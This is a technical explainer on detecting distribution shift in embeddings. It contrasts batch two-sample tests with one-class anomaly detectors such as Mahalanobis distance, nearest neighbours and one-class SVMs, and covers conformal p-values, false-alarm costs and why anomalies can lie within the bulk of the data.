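# Detecting distribution shift in learned embeddings: two-sample tests and one-class detectors

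## Testing a batch of inputs and testing one input

Distribution shift is a change in the data a machine-learning system receives, relative to the data its developers used to train and check it. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that such systems tend to fail silently. A classifier keeps labelling inputs unlike any it was trained on, but less accurately. Two families of statistical methods can detect the shift. A two-sample test compares a batch of new inputs with a collection of normal ones to check whether both come from the same distribution. A one-class detector, fitted to normal data alone, scores how unusual a single input is.

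### Encoders and embeddings

Raw pixels and words are hard to use in statistics. Two photographs of the same beach taken a second apart can differ in nearly every pixel, and two questions with the same meaning may have no words in common. Two-sample tests and one-class detectors therefore usually work on embeddings. An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the input's embedding. "Embedding" can also mean the space that contains these vectors.

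*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google encoder that accepts text, images, audio and video. The encoder cuts the input into small pieces, computes a vector for each piece, averages those vectors and maps the average to 3,072 numbers. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs, such as a question and its answer, closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart, so the distance between embeddings roughly tracks difference in meaning.

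An ordinary image classifier can also serve as an encoder. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to recognise types of scene in aerial photographs and took the vector each network computes just before its final classification layer. They then fed in photographs of the same scene types from other collections. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of those collections. The practical problem is to detect the change from the vectors, without knowing the correct labels.

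In a model extraction attack, someone sends many queries to a language-model service and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Each query may look harmless, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, embedded users' queries and compared windows of 1,500 queries with earlier, normal traffic.

### Kinds of shift

The reference sample contains inputs that represent normal conditions, and the test sample is the new batch. Their embeddings have distributions p_ref and p_test, respectively. If the encoder discards a change in the inputs, that change doesn't affect either distribution.

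In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule that links input to label stays the same. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) give new backgrounds and different sensors as examples in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In label shift, the class proportions change but each class looks as it did before. For example, when a drone turns to follow the coast, beaches may rise from 10% to 30% of its photographs. A new class may also appear, such as a flooded town when the training data had none. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) treats new classes and changed proportions together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that, without extra assumptions, the data determine neither the class proportions nor the distribution of the new class.

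One formula covers many of these cases:

p_test = (1 − λ) p_ref + λ p_anom

The test sample can be modeled as a mixture of normal and anomalous inputs, where p_anom is the distribution of the anomalous inputs and λ, the anomaly fraction, is their share of the sample. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) uses this model in particle physics, where the anomaly would be a signal from an unknown particle. Liu and colleagues use it for attack queries hidden in normal traffic. At λ = 0.05, a window of 1,500 queries contains about 75 from the attacker. If a new camera alters every photograph, λ is 1.

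The formula describes added inputs better than missing ones. Suppose a reference sample has ten equally common classes and one of them loses half its inputs. Under the formula, p_test cannot fall below (1 − λ) p_ref at any point, so λ must be at least about 0.47, even though only 5% of the data is missing. Amram and colleagues also caution that a single fraction λ cannot describe every kind of deviation.

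### The two questions in formal terms

A batch test checks whether p_test = p_ref. Rabanser and colleagues test the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal against the hypothesis that they differ, without describing what the anomalies might look like. In terms of the mixture, equality means λ = 0.

Testing one input x means checking whether x is improbable under p_ref. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines x as anomalous if p_ref(x) ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is low enough that normal inputs rarely have a density below it. If p_ref is the standard Gaussian, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs flags every x outside the interval from −1.96 to 1.96.

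Rabanser and colleagues note that shift detection reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one test example. This reduction loses the distinction between a rare input from the reference distribution and an input from a different distribution. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, p_ref describes cats. A dog comes from another distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an improbable draw from p_ref. A density threshold flags the LaPerm, and it misses the dog if the encoder places the dog among ordinary cats. Some popular detectors do not measure density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores based on a classifier's uncertainty show only whether the classifier assigns similar probabilities to several of its known labels.

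### A bump and a lone point

Amram and colleagues illustrate the difference between testing a batch and testing one input with a curve that falls steadily from left to right, with a small bump on its slope and one isolated point far to the right. For example, the reference data might follow the exponential curve e^(−x), and a test sample might contain 10,000 values.

Normally about 129 of the values fall between 2.0 and 2.1, give or take 11. If 60 anomalous values, all in that range, replace 60 normal ones, so that λ is 0.6%, the count rises to about 188. That excess is more than five standard deviations, so a test that was already monitoring the range would detect it. No single value in the range is unusual, because 12% of normal data lie further out. A detector that flags the outermost 5% of normal data flags only values above about 3.0, so it misses all 60.

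The isolated point is at 15. Among 10,000 normal values, we would expect 0.003 to fall beyond 15, so the detector flags the point. A batch comparison may well miss it, because the point shifts the cumulative share of the data by only one part in 10,000 and, as Amram and colleagues warn, some two-sample tests are insensitive to the tails.

The bump is a collective anomaly, a group of inputs that is abnormal as a group though each input alone looks normal. The far-off point is a pointwise anomaly. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives an example of a collective anomaly in which the same $75 charge keeps recurring on a card statement, though one such charge would attract no notice. A collective anomaly need not form a bump in a new place. In an experiment in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (2013), each point in the anomalous groups came from one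 of four normal components, and only the proportions of the components were abnormal. This is a small example of label shift.

Embeddings can put anomalies in the bulk, the region where reference data are dense, so the bump can matter in practice as well as in textbook examples.

### Reading the error rates

The null hypothesis is the default assumption that a test can reject. For a batch, the null hypothesis is that the batch and the reference sample come from the same distribution, p_test = p_ref. The test computes a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the two samples differ more, and compares it with the values expected if the null hypothesis is true.

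The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. If 12 of 1,000 normal batches give a statistic that large, the p-value is about 0.012. This does not mean that the batch has a 1.2% chance of being normal. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values, including that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found this misinterpretation and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

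The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that a method wrongly flags. A test that rejects whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 should flag about 10 of 200 normal batches. At a given rate, the number of false alarms depends on whether the method tests single inputs or batches. With a million normal inputs a day, a detector that tests each input at a 5% false-positive rate raises 50,000 false alarms, while a test at the same rate on batches of 1,500 raises about 33.

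Power is the probability that a test detects a shift that is present, at a fixed false-positive rate. In the query-traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues detected 59.0% of windows in which 5% of queries came from an attacker and 93.7% of windows in which 10% did, while flagging 0.3% of normal windows. Another score in their comparison detected 70.5% of the windows with 5% attacker queries but flagged 14.2% of normal windows, so its higher detection rate does not show that it has greater power.

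Even a powerful test can produce mostly false alarms if shifts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 batches have shifted, the power is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%. The test then raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates anomalies from normal inputs without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that the score ranks a random anomaly above a random normal input (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). If two anomalies score 5 and 2 and three normal inputs score 4, 3 and 1, the anomaly ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 on average for random scores.

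A detector with a fairly good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. On one pair of photograph collections, the best single-input score that Almansour and Tonguz tried reached an AUROC of 0.773. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of the shifted photographs, it also flagged 85% of the normal ones.

### Why AUROC and power are not comparable

AUROC for single inputs measures how well a score separates p_anom from p_ref. Unlike the power of a batch test, it does not depend on the anomaly fraction or the number of inputs.

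A simple calculation shows how much the results of testing a batch and testing one input can differ. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and anomalies score higher by a fixed amount on average. Comparing a batch's mean score with a known reference mean, at a false-positive rate of 5%, turns the detector into a crude batch test.

| AUROC for single inputs | Anomaly fraction λ | Inputs in the batch | Power of the batch test |
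|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1 | 1,000 | over 99% |
| 0.56 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 0.56 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 6% |

A batch test will almost certainly detect a shift that affects the whole batch, even if it uses a score that is almost useless on single inputs. But when only one input in a thousand is anomalous, the test's detection rate is barely above its false-positive rate, even with a nearly perfect score. Checking each score individually would reveal that input.

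The drone over the coast is a starker case. About 300 of 1,000 new photographs show beaches, where 100 would be normal, an excess of some twenty standard deviations. But if each photograph were scored on its own by the ratio of the two densities, p_test/p_ref, the AUROC for telling new photographs from reference ones would be only 0.60 (with ties counted as half), because most of the new photographs are just like the old. Paplhám and colleagues note that no score gives a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than such a ratio.

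AUROC is related to two-sample testing. *UN-AVOIDS* (2021) notes that it can be computed from the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts the pairs in which a member of one group outranks a member of the other. Statisticians use that count to test whether two groups differ, but to judge whether an excess of such pairs could be due to chance, they also need the group sizes, which AUROC leaves out. In *AutoSciDACT*, Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize earlier work on anomalies in embeddings for relying mainly on AUROC and not quantifying the statistical significance of its findings.

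Published figures need careful reading for the same reason. Almansour and Tonguz judge detection to be stronger on windows than on single photographs, but they measure the share of shifted windows detected in the first case, and AUROC and false alarms at a fixed detection rate in the second. AUROC can also apply to batches. *CADet* (2022) reports it for a two-sample test on sets of 3 to 20 images, where it is the probability that a shifted set ranks above a normal set.

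### What each method needs and returns

A two-sample test compares a reference sample with a test sample, both embedded by the same encoder. It returns a statistic and a p-value, which give one decision about the whole batch. The reference sample must be accurate, because an imprecise one can lead to a rejection even when the new data contain nothing anomalous, as Amram and colleagues point out. The decision does not apply to individual inputs, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot determine whether a given input is out of distribution. The test also cannot run until the batch is full, which in the aerial study meant waiting for 16, 32 or 64 photographs.

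A one-class detector needs the reference sample in advance, to fit the score and choose a threshold. After that, it needs only an input's embedding to compute a score and, using the threshold, decide whether to flag the input. The single-photograph methods that Almansour and Tonguz timed took between about 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds each, excluding the encoder's running time. Getting a p-value for a batch requires a further statistical test on the flagged inputs, using an estimate of how many flags normal data would produce.

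## Building a one-class detector on embeddings

To build a one-class detector, a developer embeds a collection of normal inputs and splits the embeddings into a fitting set and a calibration set. The developer uses the fitting set to construct a score that should be higher the less an input resembles normal data. The calibration set is held out from fitting and used to choose a threshold. For a false-positive rate of about 5%, the developer chooses a threshold that 5% of the calibration scores exceed, and the detector flags new inputs that score above it.

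The calibration set must be separate because scores are usually lower on the fitting set than on other normal data. Suppose the fitting set has 5,000 embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, all from one Gaussian distribution, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, defined below. The score averages about 1,000 on the fitting set but about 1,250 on new normal inputs, because the fit partly reflects chance patterns in the 5,000 embeddings. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting set would flag more than 99% of new normal inputs.

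### Mahalanobis distance

Normal embeddings usually vary more in some directions than in others. A deviation of a given size is more surprising in a direction where they vary little, and the Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For an embedding z, it uses the mean m of the fitting set and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

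d²(z) = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

For example, two-dimensional embeddings might have mean (0, 0) and covariance Σ = diag(4, 1). The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is then 4²/4 = 4 for the point (4, 0) and 3²/1 = 9 for the point (0, 3). If the data are Gaussian, 95% of normal inputs have a squared distance below 5.99, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A detector with this threshold flags (0, 3), which is three standard deviations from the mean, but not (4, 0), which is only two standard deviations away despite being farther in Euclidean distance.

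A classifier's embeddings tend to form one cluster per class, and their overall mean may fall in the empty space between clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore compute a mean m_c for each class c. They estimate one shared covariance matrix from the deviations of all inputs from their own class's mean, and score an input by its distance to the closest class:

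s(z) = min_c (z − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_c)

Suppose two equally common classes have means (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and each varies around its mean as in the example above. The point (0, 0) is far from every normal input, but it is the overall mean, so a single fit gives it a distance of zero. With a separate mean for each class, its squared distance to either mean is 10²/4 = 25, well above the threshold.

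A large distance means a low density under the closest class's Gaussian. The logarithm of that density is −d²/2 plus a constant, which is the same for every class because the classes share Σ. Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the form that a standard classifier's final layer computes. But a classifier can also produce good class probabilities from embeddings that are far from Gaussian.

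*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tests the Gaussian model on image classifiers. One test uses the lengths of the embeddings, which hardly vary if the data are Gaussian with many dimensions. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard Gaussian values has a length of about 32, give or take 0.7. In several networks, the lengths varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes, and some classes were more spread out than others. In one of these networks, long embeddings received high anomaly scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the inputs were normal. Plain black or single-colour images often have short embeddings, so they could pass as normal.

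As a remedy, Müller and Hein propose dividing every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the scores. At a 5% false-positive rate, this lowered the average share of missed anomalies for 41 of 44 image classifiers. Two of the three exceptions came from a family of networks whose embedding lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts. A developer can judge whether the step is likely to help by looking at the lengths of normal embeddings, without needing any anomalies.

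### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A detector can also avoid assuming any particular shape for the normal data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length 1 and score a new input by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the fitting set:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Here z_(k) is the k-th closest fitting embedding to z. The method needs neither class labels nor a covariance matrix.

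This distance also measures density indirectly. A ball of radius r_k around z contains k of the n fitting embeddings, so the density near z is roughly k/n divided by the ball's volume. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, with n = 1,000 and k = 10. If an input's tenth-nearest neighbour is 0.05 away, ten values lie within an interval of length 0.1, so the estimated density is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the tenth-nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, the estimated density is 0.01.

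If k is 1, one anomaly in the fitting set is enough to make similar anomalies look normal. If k is too large, the detector may flag an entire rare class. For example, if a legitimate class has only 30 examples in the fitting set and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of each new member must belong to another class, possibly a distant one. The best k also depends on the size of the fitting set. Sun and colleagues found that k = 1,000 worked best with the full ImageNet collection, which has about 1,000 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. With a random 1% of the photographs, k = 10 worked best, and the detector was about as accurate.

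Scaling the embeddings to length 1 had a much larger effect. Without it, the detector missed nearly all the anomalies in their ImageNet experiment. The normal photographs had longer embeddings than the anomalous ones, so they could lie far from one another even when they pointed in similar directions. Müller and Hein found that anomalies do not have shorter embeddings in every network, so length alone is not a reliable sign.

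DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, the guide to a software toolkit for checking datasets, describes a variant that averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues found the two versions about equally accurate. The guide also warns that the method must store or index all the reference embeddings. At four bytes per number, a million embeddings of 3,072 numbers take up about 12 gigabytes, whereas their covariance matrix takes up less than 40 megabytes.

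### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the normal data. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to find a simple region that new normal inputs fall outside with a probability ν chosen in advance. Their method measures similarity with a kernel, often the Gaussian kernel

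K(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The detector adds up the new input's similarities to the fitting embeddings, each with a weight α_i, and flags the input if the total is below a cut-off b:

Σ α_i K(z_i, z) < b

To find the weights and the cut-off, the method treats each embedding as a point in a larger space where the kernel is the inner product. It then finds the plane that separates the fitting data from the origin by the widest margin, while allowing some points to fall on the wrong side. In the original space, this plane becomes a curved boundary, which may be in several separate pieces.

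The weights sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/(νn). With n = 10,000 and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 0.002, so at least 500 embeddings must have a positive weight; those that do are called support vectors. Every embedding used for fitting that lies outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most 500 can lie outside. Embeddings well inside the boundary have zero weight, so the detector doesn't need to store them.

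Choosing the bandwidth σ is harder than choosing ν. If σ is very small, only points very close to a support vector count as similar to it, and the detector flags almost every new input. If σ is very large, the boundary becomes smooth and may enclose the empty space between clusters. In both cases, ν still limits the share of fitting data outside the boundary, so that share can't be used to detect a bad bandwidth. A high false-positive rate on a calibration set can show that σ is too small, but the calibration set can't show that σ is too large.

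### Density estimates and isolation forests

A detector can estimate the density p̂ of the fitting embeddings and score a new embedding z, usually by −log p̂(z). A kernel density estimate centers a narrow Gaussian on each fitting embedding and averages their values at z. A one-class support vector machine with the same kernel and ν = 1 weights every fitting embedding equally, so its kernel sum is proportional to the kernel density estimate. A Gaussian mixture instead models the density as a weighted sum of a few Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance.

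Neural networks can estimate more complicated densities, but this flexibility does not guarantee a better detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, leaving out seven protein families. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic data. The trained model mostly gave lower densities to the missing families, but the values overlapped considerably with those of the training data, and one set of simple structures wrongly appeared normal.

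Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It uses random cuts instead of distances. Each tree picks a coordinate and a cutting point at random, splits a sample of the fitting data there, and repeats this within each part. Points far from the others end up alone after fewer cuts, so a point's score is higher the fewer cuts it needs on average over many trees. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points within a finite sample.

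An isolation forest can miss unusual combinations of values because each cut uses only one coordinate. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The values 1 and −1 are ordinary separately but very unusual as a pair, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 40. If these are two coordinates among a thousand, random cuts will seldom involve them.

### From a score to a p-value

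Raw scores have no common scale. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 is large in two dimensions and tiny in a thousand. The chi-squared threshold of 5.99 also depends on the data being Gaussian, which embeddings often are not. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to convert any score into a p-value without assuming a particular distribution. If higher scores are more unusual, the conformal p-value of a new input is

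p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

where n is now the size of the calibration set. Suppose 29 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input. The p-value is 30/1,000 = 0.03, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags the input.

If the new input is normal and independent of the calibration inputs, its score comes from the same distribution as theirs. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. In general, a normal input has a p-value of at most t with probability at most t. This holds for small samples and for any score, provided the calibration set was not used to fit the score.

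The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches any anomalies. A detector that gave each input a random score would satisfy it too, while flagging only 5% of anomalies. The guarantee fails if the calibration set does not represent current normal conditions. If all the calibration photographs come from sunny flights, the drone's detector may flag far more than 5% of normal photographs on a cloudy day.

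The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With any one set, the actual false-positive rate may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues explain that, for a continuous score, this rate follows a beta distribution that depends only on n and the chosen level. The table gives the resulting ranges for a level of 5%.

| Inputs in the calibration set | Range that contains the actual false-positive rate 95% of the time |
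|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Developers who need more assurance can use adjusted p-values, which Bates and colleagues designed to be valid at every threshold simultaneously for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes the detector less sensitive because it raises p-values, for example from about 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration inputs. P-values computed from the same calibration set are also slightly dependent, which matters when pooling them over a batch.

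### The cost of a 5% false-positive rate

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous, and the detector catches 90 of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its 5,085 alarms are correct. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, a reviewer spends about 170 hours finding 90 anomalies. Bates and colleagues give the example of suspicious financial transactions, where someone may have to review each alarm and contact the customer.

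For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, even if the detector still caught all 90 anomalies at the stricter threshold. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than about 1,100 calibration inputs could never flag anything at that level. Keeping the actual rate close to the target takes many more inputs. Even with 28,000, the actual rate's standard deviation would be about a fifth of the target.

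### The low-density assumption

A detector also needs some assumption about where anomalies lie, because the fitting set contains no examples of them. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, state the usual assumption precisely. They choose a background distribution µ and write h(z) for the density of normal data relative to µ. This is the probability of a small region around z under the reference distribution, divided by its probability under µ. An input is anomalous if

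h(z) ≤ ρ

for a fixed level ρ. A detector built on this definition is useful if real anomalies mostly fall in this region and normal inputs rarely do.

The background distribution matters because density depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose normal inputs produce a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no value is more unusual than another. If the encoder returns the square of that number, the values bunch up near 0 and thin out towards 1. A detector that flags the 5% of normal inputs with the lowest density now flags those whose original number was above 0.95, even though the inputs haven't changed. Squaring the background values as well would leave h unchanged.

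Steinwart and colleagues point out that Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour density estimates all implicitly use a uniform background. A developer who uses these methods on embeddings therefore relies on the encoder's scale, often without realising it. Müller and Hein discuss the relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses a different background. It takes an input's squared distance to the closest class and subtracts its squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the normal data. This amounts to comparing the class's density with that of the single Gaussian, so directions in which both fits agree count for less.

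We can also think of the background µ as a guess about the anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues show that finding the region where h is above ρ is equivalent to training a classifier to separate normal data from artificial data drawn from µ. With the right weights on the two kinds of error, the best possible classifier has its boundary where h = ρ. Developers can therefore compare detectors, or bandwidths, without any real anomalies by measuring how often each one flags held-out normal data and how often it accepts artificial data. The quality of this comparison depends on how well µ is chosen.

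If real anomalies follow µ, no score separates them from normal inputs better than h, because 1/h is then the ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal density. In their analysis of nearest-neighbour distance, Sun and colleagues similarly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the region where normal data are sparse. They prove that a suitable threshold on r_k then gives the same decisions as the optimal classifier with estimated densities.

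The assumption that anomalies lie far from the normal data is reasonable when a fault produces embeddings unlike any normal ones. A cracked lens or a corrupted file may do this. The assumption can also hold for a new class if the encoder responds to the features that distinguish it from the known classes. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) recommends distance-based methods for anomalies in the extreme tails of the normal data. These methods are of little use if the encoder places the anomalies in the bulk of the normal data.

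When anomalies are far from normal data, a batch test adds little to a one-class detector. The detector can respond to the first anomalous input, and it catches a lone distant point that a batch comparison may miss. It is also fast, and in the ImageNet experiment, searching the full collection for neighbours raised the processing time from about 7 to 10 milliseconds per photograph.

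## Why anomalies can lie within the bulk of an embedding

An anomaly can be obvious to a person in the input and still have an embedding surrounded by normal ones. The encoder may have discarded the feature that distinguishes the anomaly, or the embedding may retain that feature but the detector's score may not reflect it. In a harder case, each anomalous input is ordinary on its own, and only the number of such inputs is unusual. A better encoder or score would not help a one-class detector in that case, but a batch test may still detect the change.

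### Features the encoder discards

A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified about 95% of new photographs correctly. They then gave it photographs of dogs. A network can tell a cat from a truck using only features that most furry animals share, and the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

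To measure the same problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of both normal and anomalous images. It then has to separate new images of the two kinds. A real detector never sees the anomalies in advance, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best result any detector could get from those embeddings. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 1 to indistinguishable features and call it an irreducible error. They computed it for four networks trained on ImageNet, with anomalies from three other collections, which contained new kinds of object, close-ups of textures, and photographs of plants and animals. On the harder collections, even the oracle confused many anomalies with normal images.

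Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is a little too strong. A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, which can't isolate anomalies that form a small clump in the middle of the normal data, though a curved boundary could. The error is therefore better read as an estimate of the lost information, and probably a somewhat high one.

### Features that drown out the difference

Li and colleagues attribute a second part of the error to irrelevant features. The embedding contains the difference between the anomaly and normal data, but the detector adds it to many unrelated differences.

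Suppose normal embeddings have 256 independent coordinates, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and an anomaly raises one of them by 3. At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector that used this coordinate alone would catch 85% of the anomalies. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of all 256 squared coordinates. On normal inputs it averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 23. The anomaly raises that average by only 9, so a detector that thresholds this distance catches about 11% of the anomalies at the same false-positive rate.

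To estimate how much this matters in practice, Li and colleagues pooled normal and anomalous embeddings and found their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

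A developer can't use this remedy without knowing what the anomalies will be. In one network, the 32 components that worked best for detecting new kinds of object made the detector worse at finding textures, plants and animals. Some methods, such as the relative Mahalanobis distance, are meant to identify the useful directions from normal data alone, but they helped little or not at all when the transformers were tested on the new kinds of object.

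### Density depends on the coordinates

Squaring an evenly spread number creates regions of low density that were not there before. It can also remove them. If y is a one-to-one function of z, the two densities are related by

p_Y(y) = p_Z(z) / |dy/dz|

so density falls where the function stretches the axis and rises where it compresses it.

Suppose an encoder returns a number z between 0 and 1, and normal inputs have density 2z, so values near 0 are rare. Replacing z with y = z² divides the density by the derivative, 2z, so the new density is 2z/2z = 1 everywhere. Squaring again gives z⁴, whose density, 1/(2z²), is lowest near 1.

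| What the encoder returns | Density at z = 0.1 | Density at z = 0.9 | The 5% of normal inputs with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | 1.8 | z below 0.22 |
| z² | 1 | 1 | undefined, as all densities are equal |
| z⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | z above 0.97 |

All three encoders retain the same information, but a density detector flags one end of the data under the first encoder and the opposite end under the third.

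Squaring flattens this density because z² is the share of normal inputs at or below z. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe how to do the same in many dimensions. Their method replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, then each later coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. Under mild conditions, the result is uniform over a cube, so a detector that relies on density cannot distinguish between points in it. They also prove that stretching a single coordinate can give every point almost any density, including densities that reverse the original ranking.

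An encoder can produce embeddings that exactly follow a standard Gaussian and still place anomalies near the centre. For a standard Gaussian with at least two dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous, invertible map that leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely tamper with an encoder to mislead a detector, but point out that cameras, image processing and training all set a scale for reasons unrelated to anomalies. In one of their examples, most pixels are shades of black and a few are white. The black shades fill a volume about a thousand times larger than the white ones, so white pixels can be a thousand times rarer and still have the same density. A density detector accepts the white pixels, which stand out to the eye, and flags a dark grey that is hard to see.

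Evidence also comes from ordinary encoders. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet embeddings, then replaced the estimated covariance step by step with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Each step made the model fit the normal data worse but detect anomalies better. In their simple example of this effect, normal data follow N(0, 1) and anomalies follow N(2, 1). The true density of the normal data ranks inputs by |z|, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while a badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks them by z and reaches 0.92.

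The density ratio p_test/p_ref doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Such a change also can't make equal distributions different or different distributions equal, so it doesn't affect the correct answer to a two-sample test. It can still affect how much data a test requires, since most tests measure distances.

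### Typical points are far from the densest point

In high dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost no data. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions is highest at the origin and falls off as exp(−‖z‖²/2). But the lengths of samples from this Gaussian cluster near √256 = 16, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

A point of length 12 has about 2 × 10²⁴ times the density of a point of length 16, but only about two draws in a billion are that short because there is so little volume near the origin. A thin shell of radius 16 has nearly 10³² times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 12, which more than makes up for its lower density. The Mahalanobis distance would rank the point of length 12 as more normal than practically every normal input.

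Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose checking whether data have a typical density instead of a high one. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p over its own draws. A batch of M inputs belongs to the typical set if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(z_i) − H| ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε. For a single point and the 256-dimensional Gaussian, the left side equals half the difference between 256 and the squared length. It is below about 22 for 95% of normal draws, but 56 for a point of length 12.

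This work began with a puzzle about generative models, which can assign a density to an image. Models trained on *CIFAR-10*, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to their own training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that these densities alone cannot identify inputs that resemble the training data. Yet images drawn from these models never look like house numbers, much as draws from the Gaussian never have length 12.

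Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a batch test and set its tolerance with held-out normal images. With a model called Glow, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of normal batches at either size. The test fails when anomalies have the usual density. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave nearly the same densities to pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches even when each contained 25 letters. A kernel-based two-sample test, which compares more than the average density, flagged every batch of ten letters.

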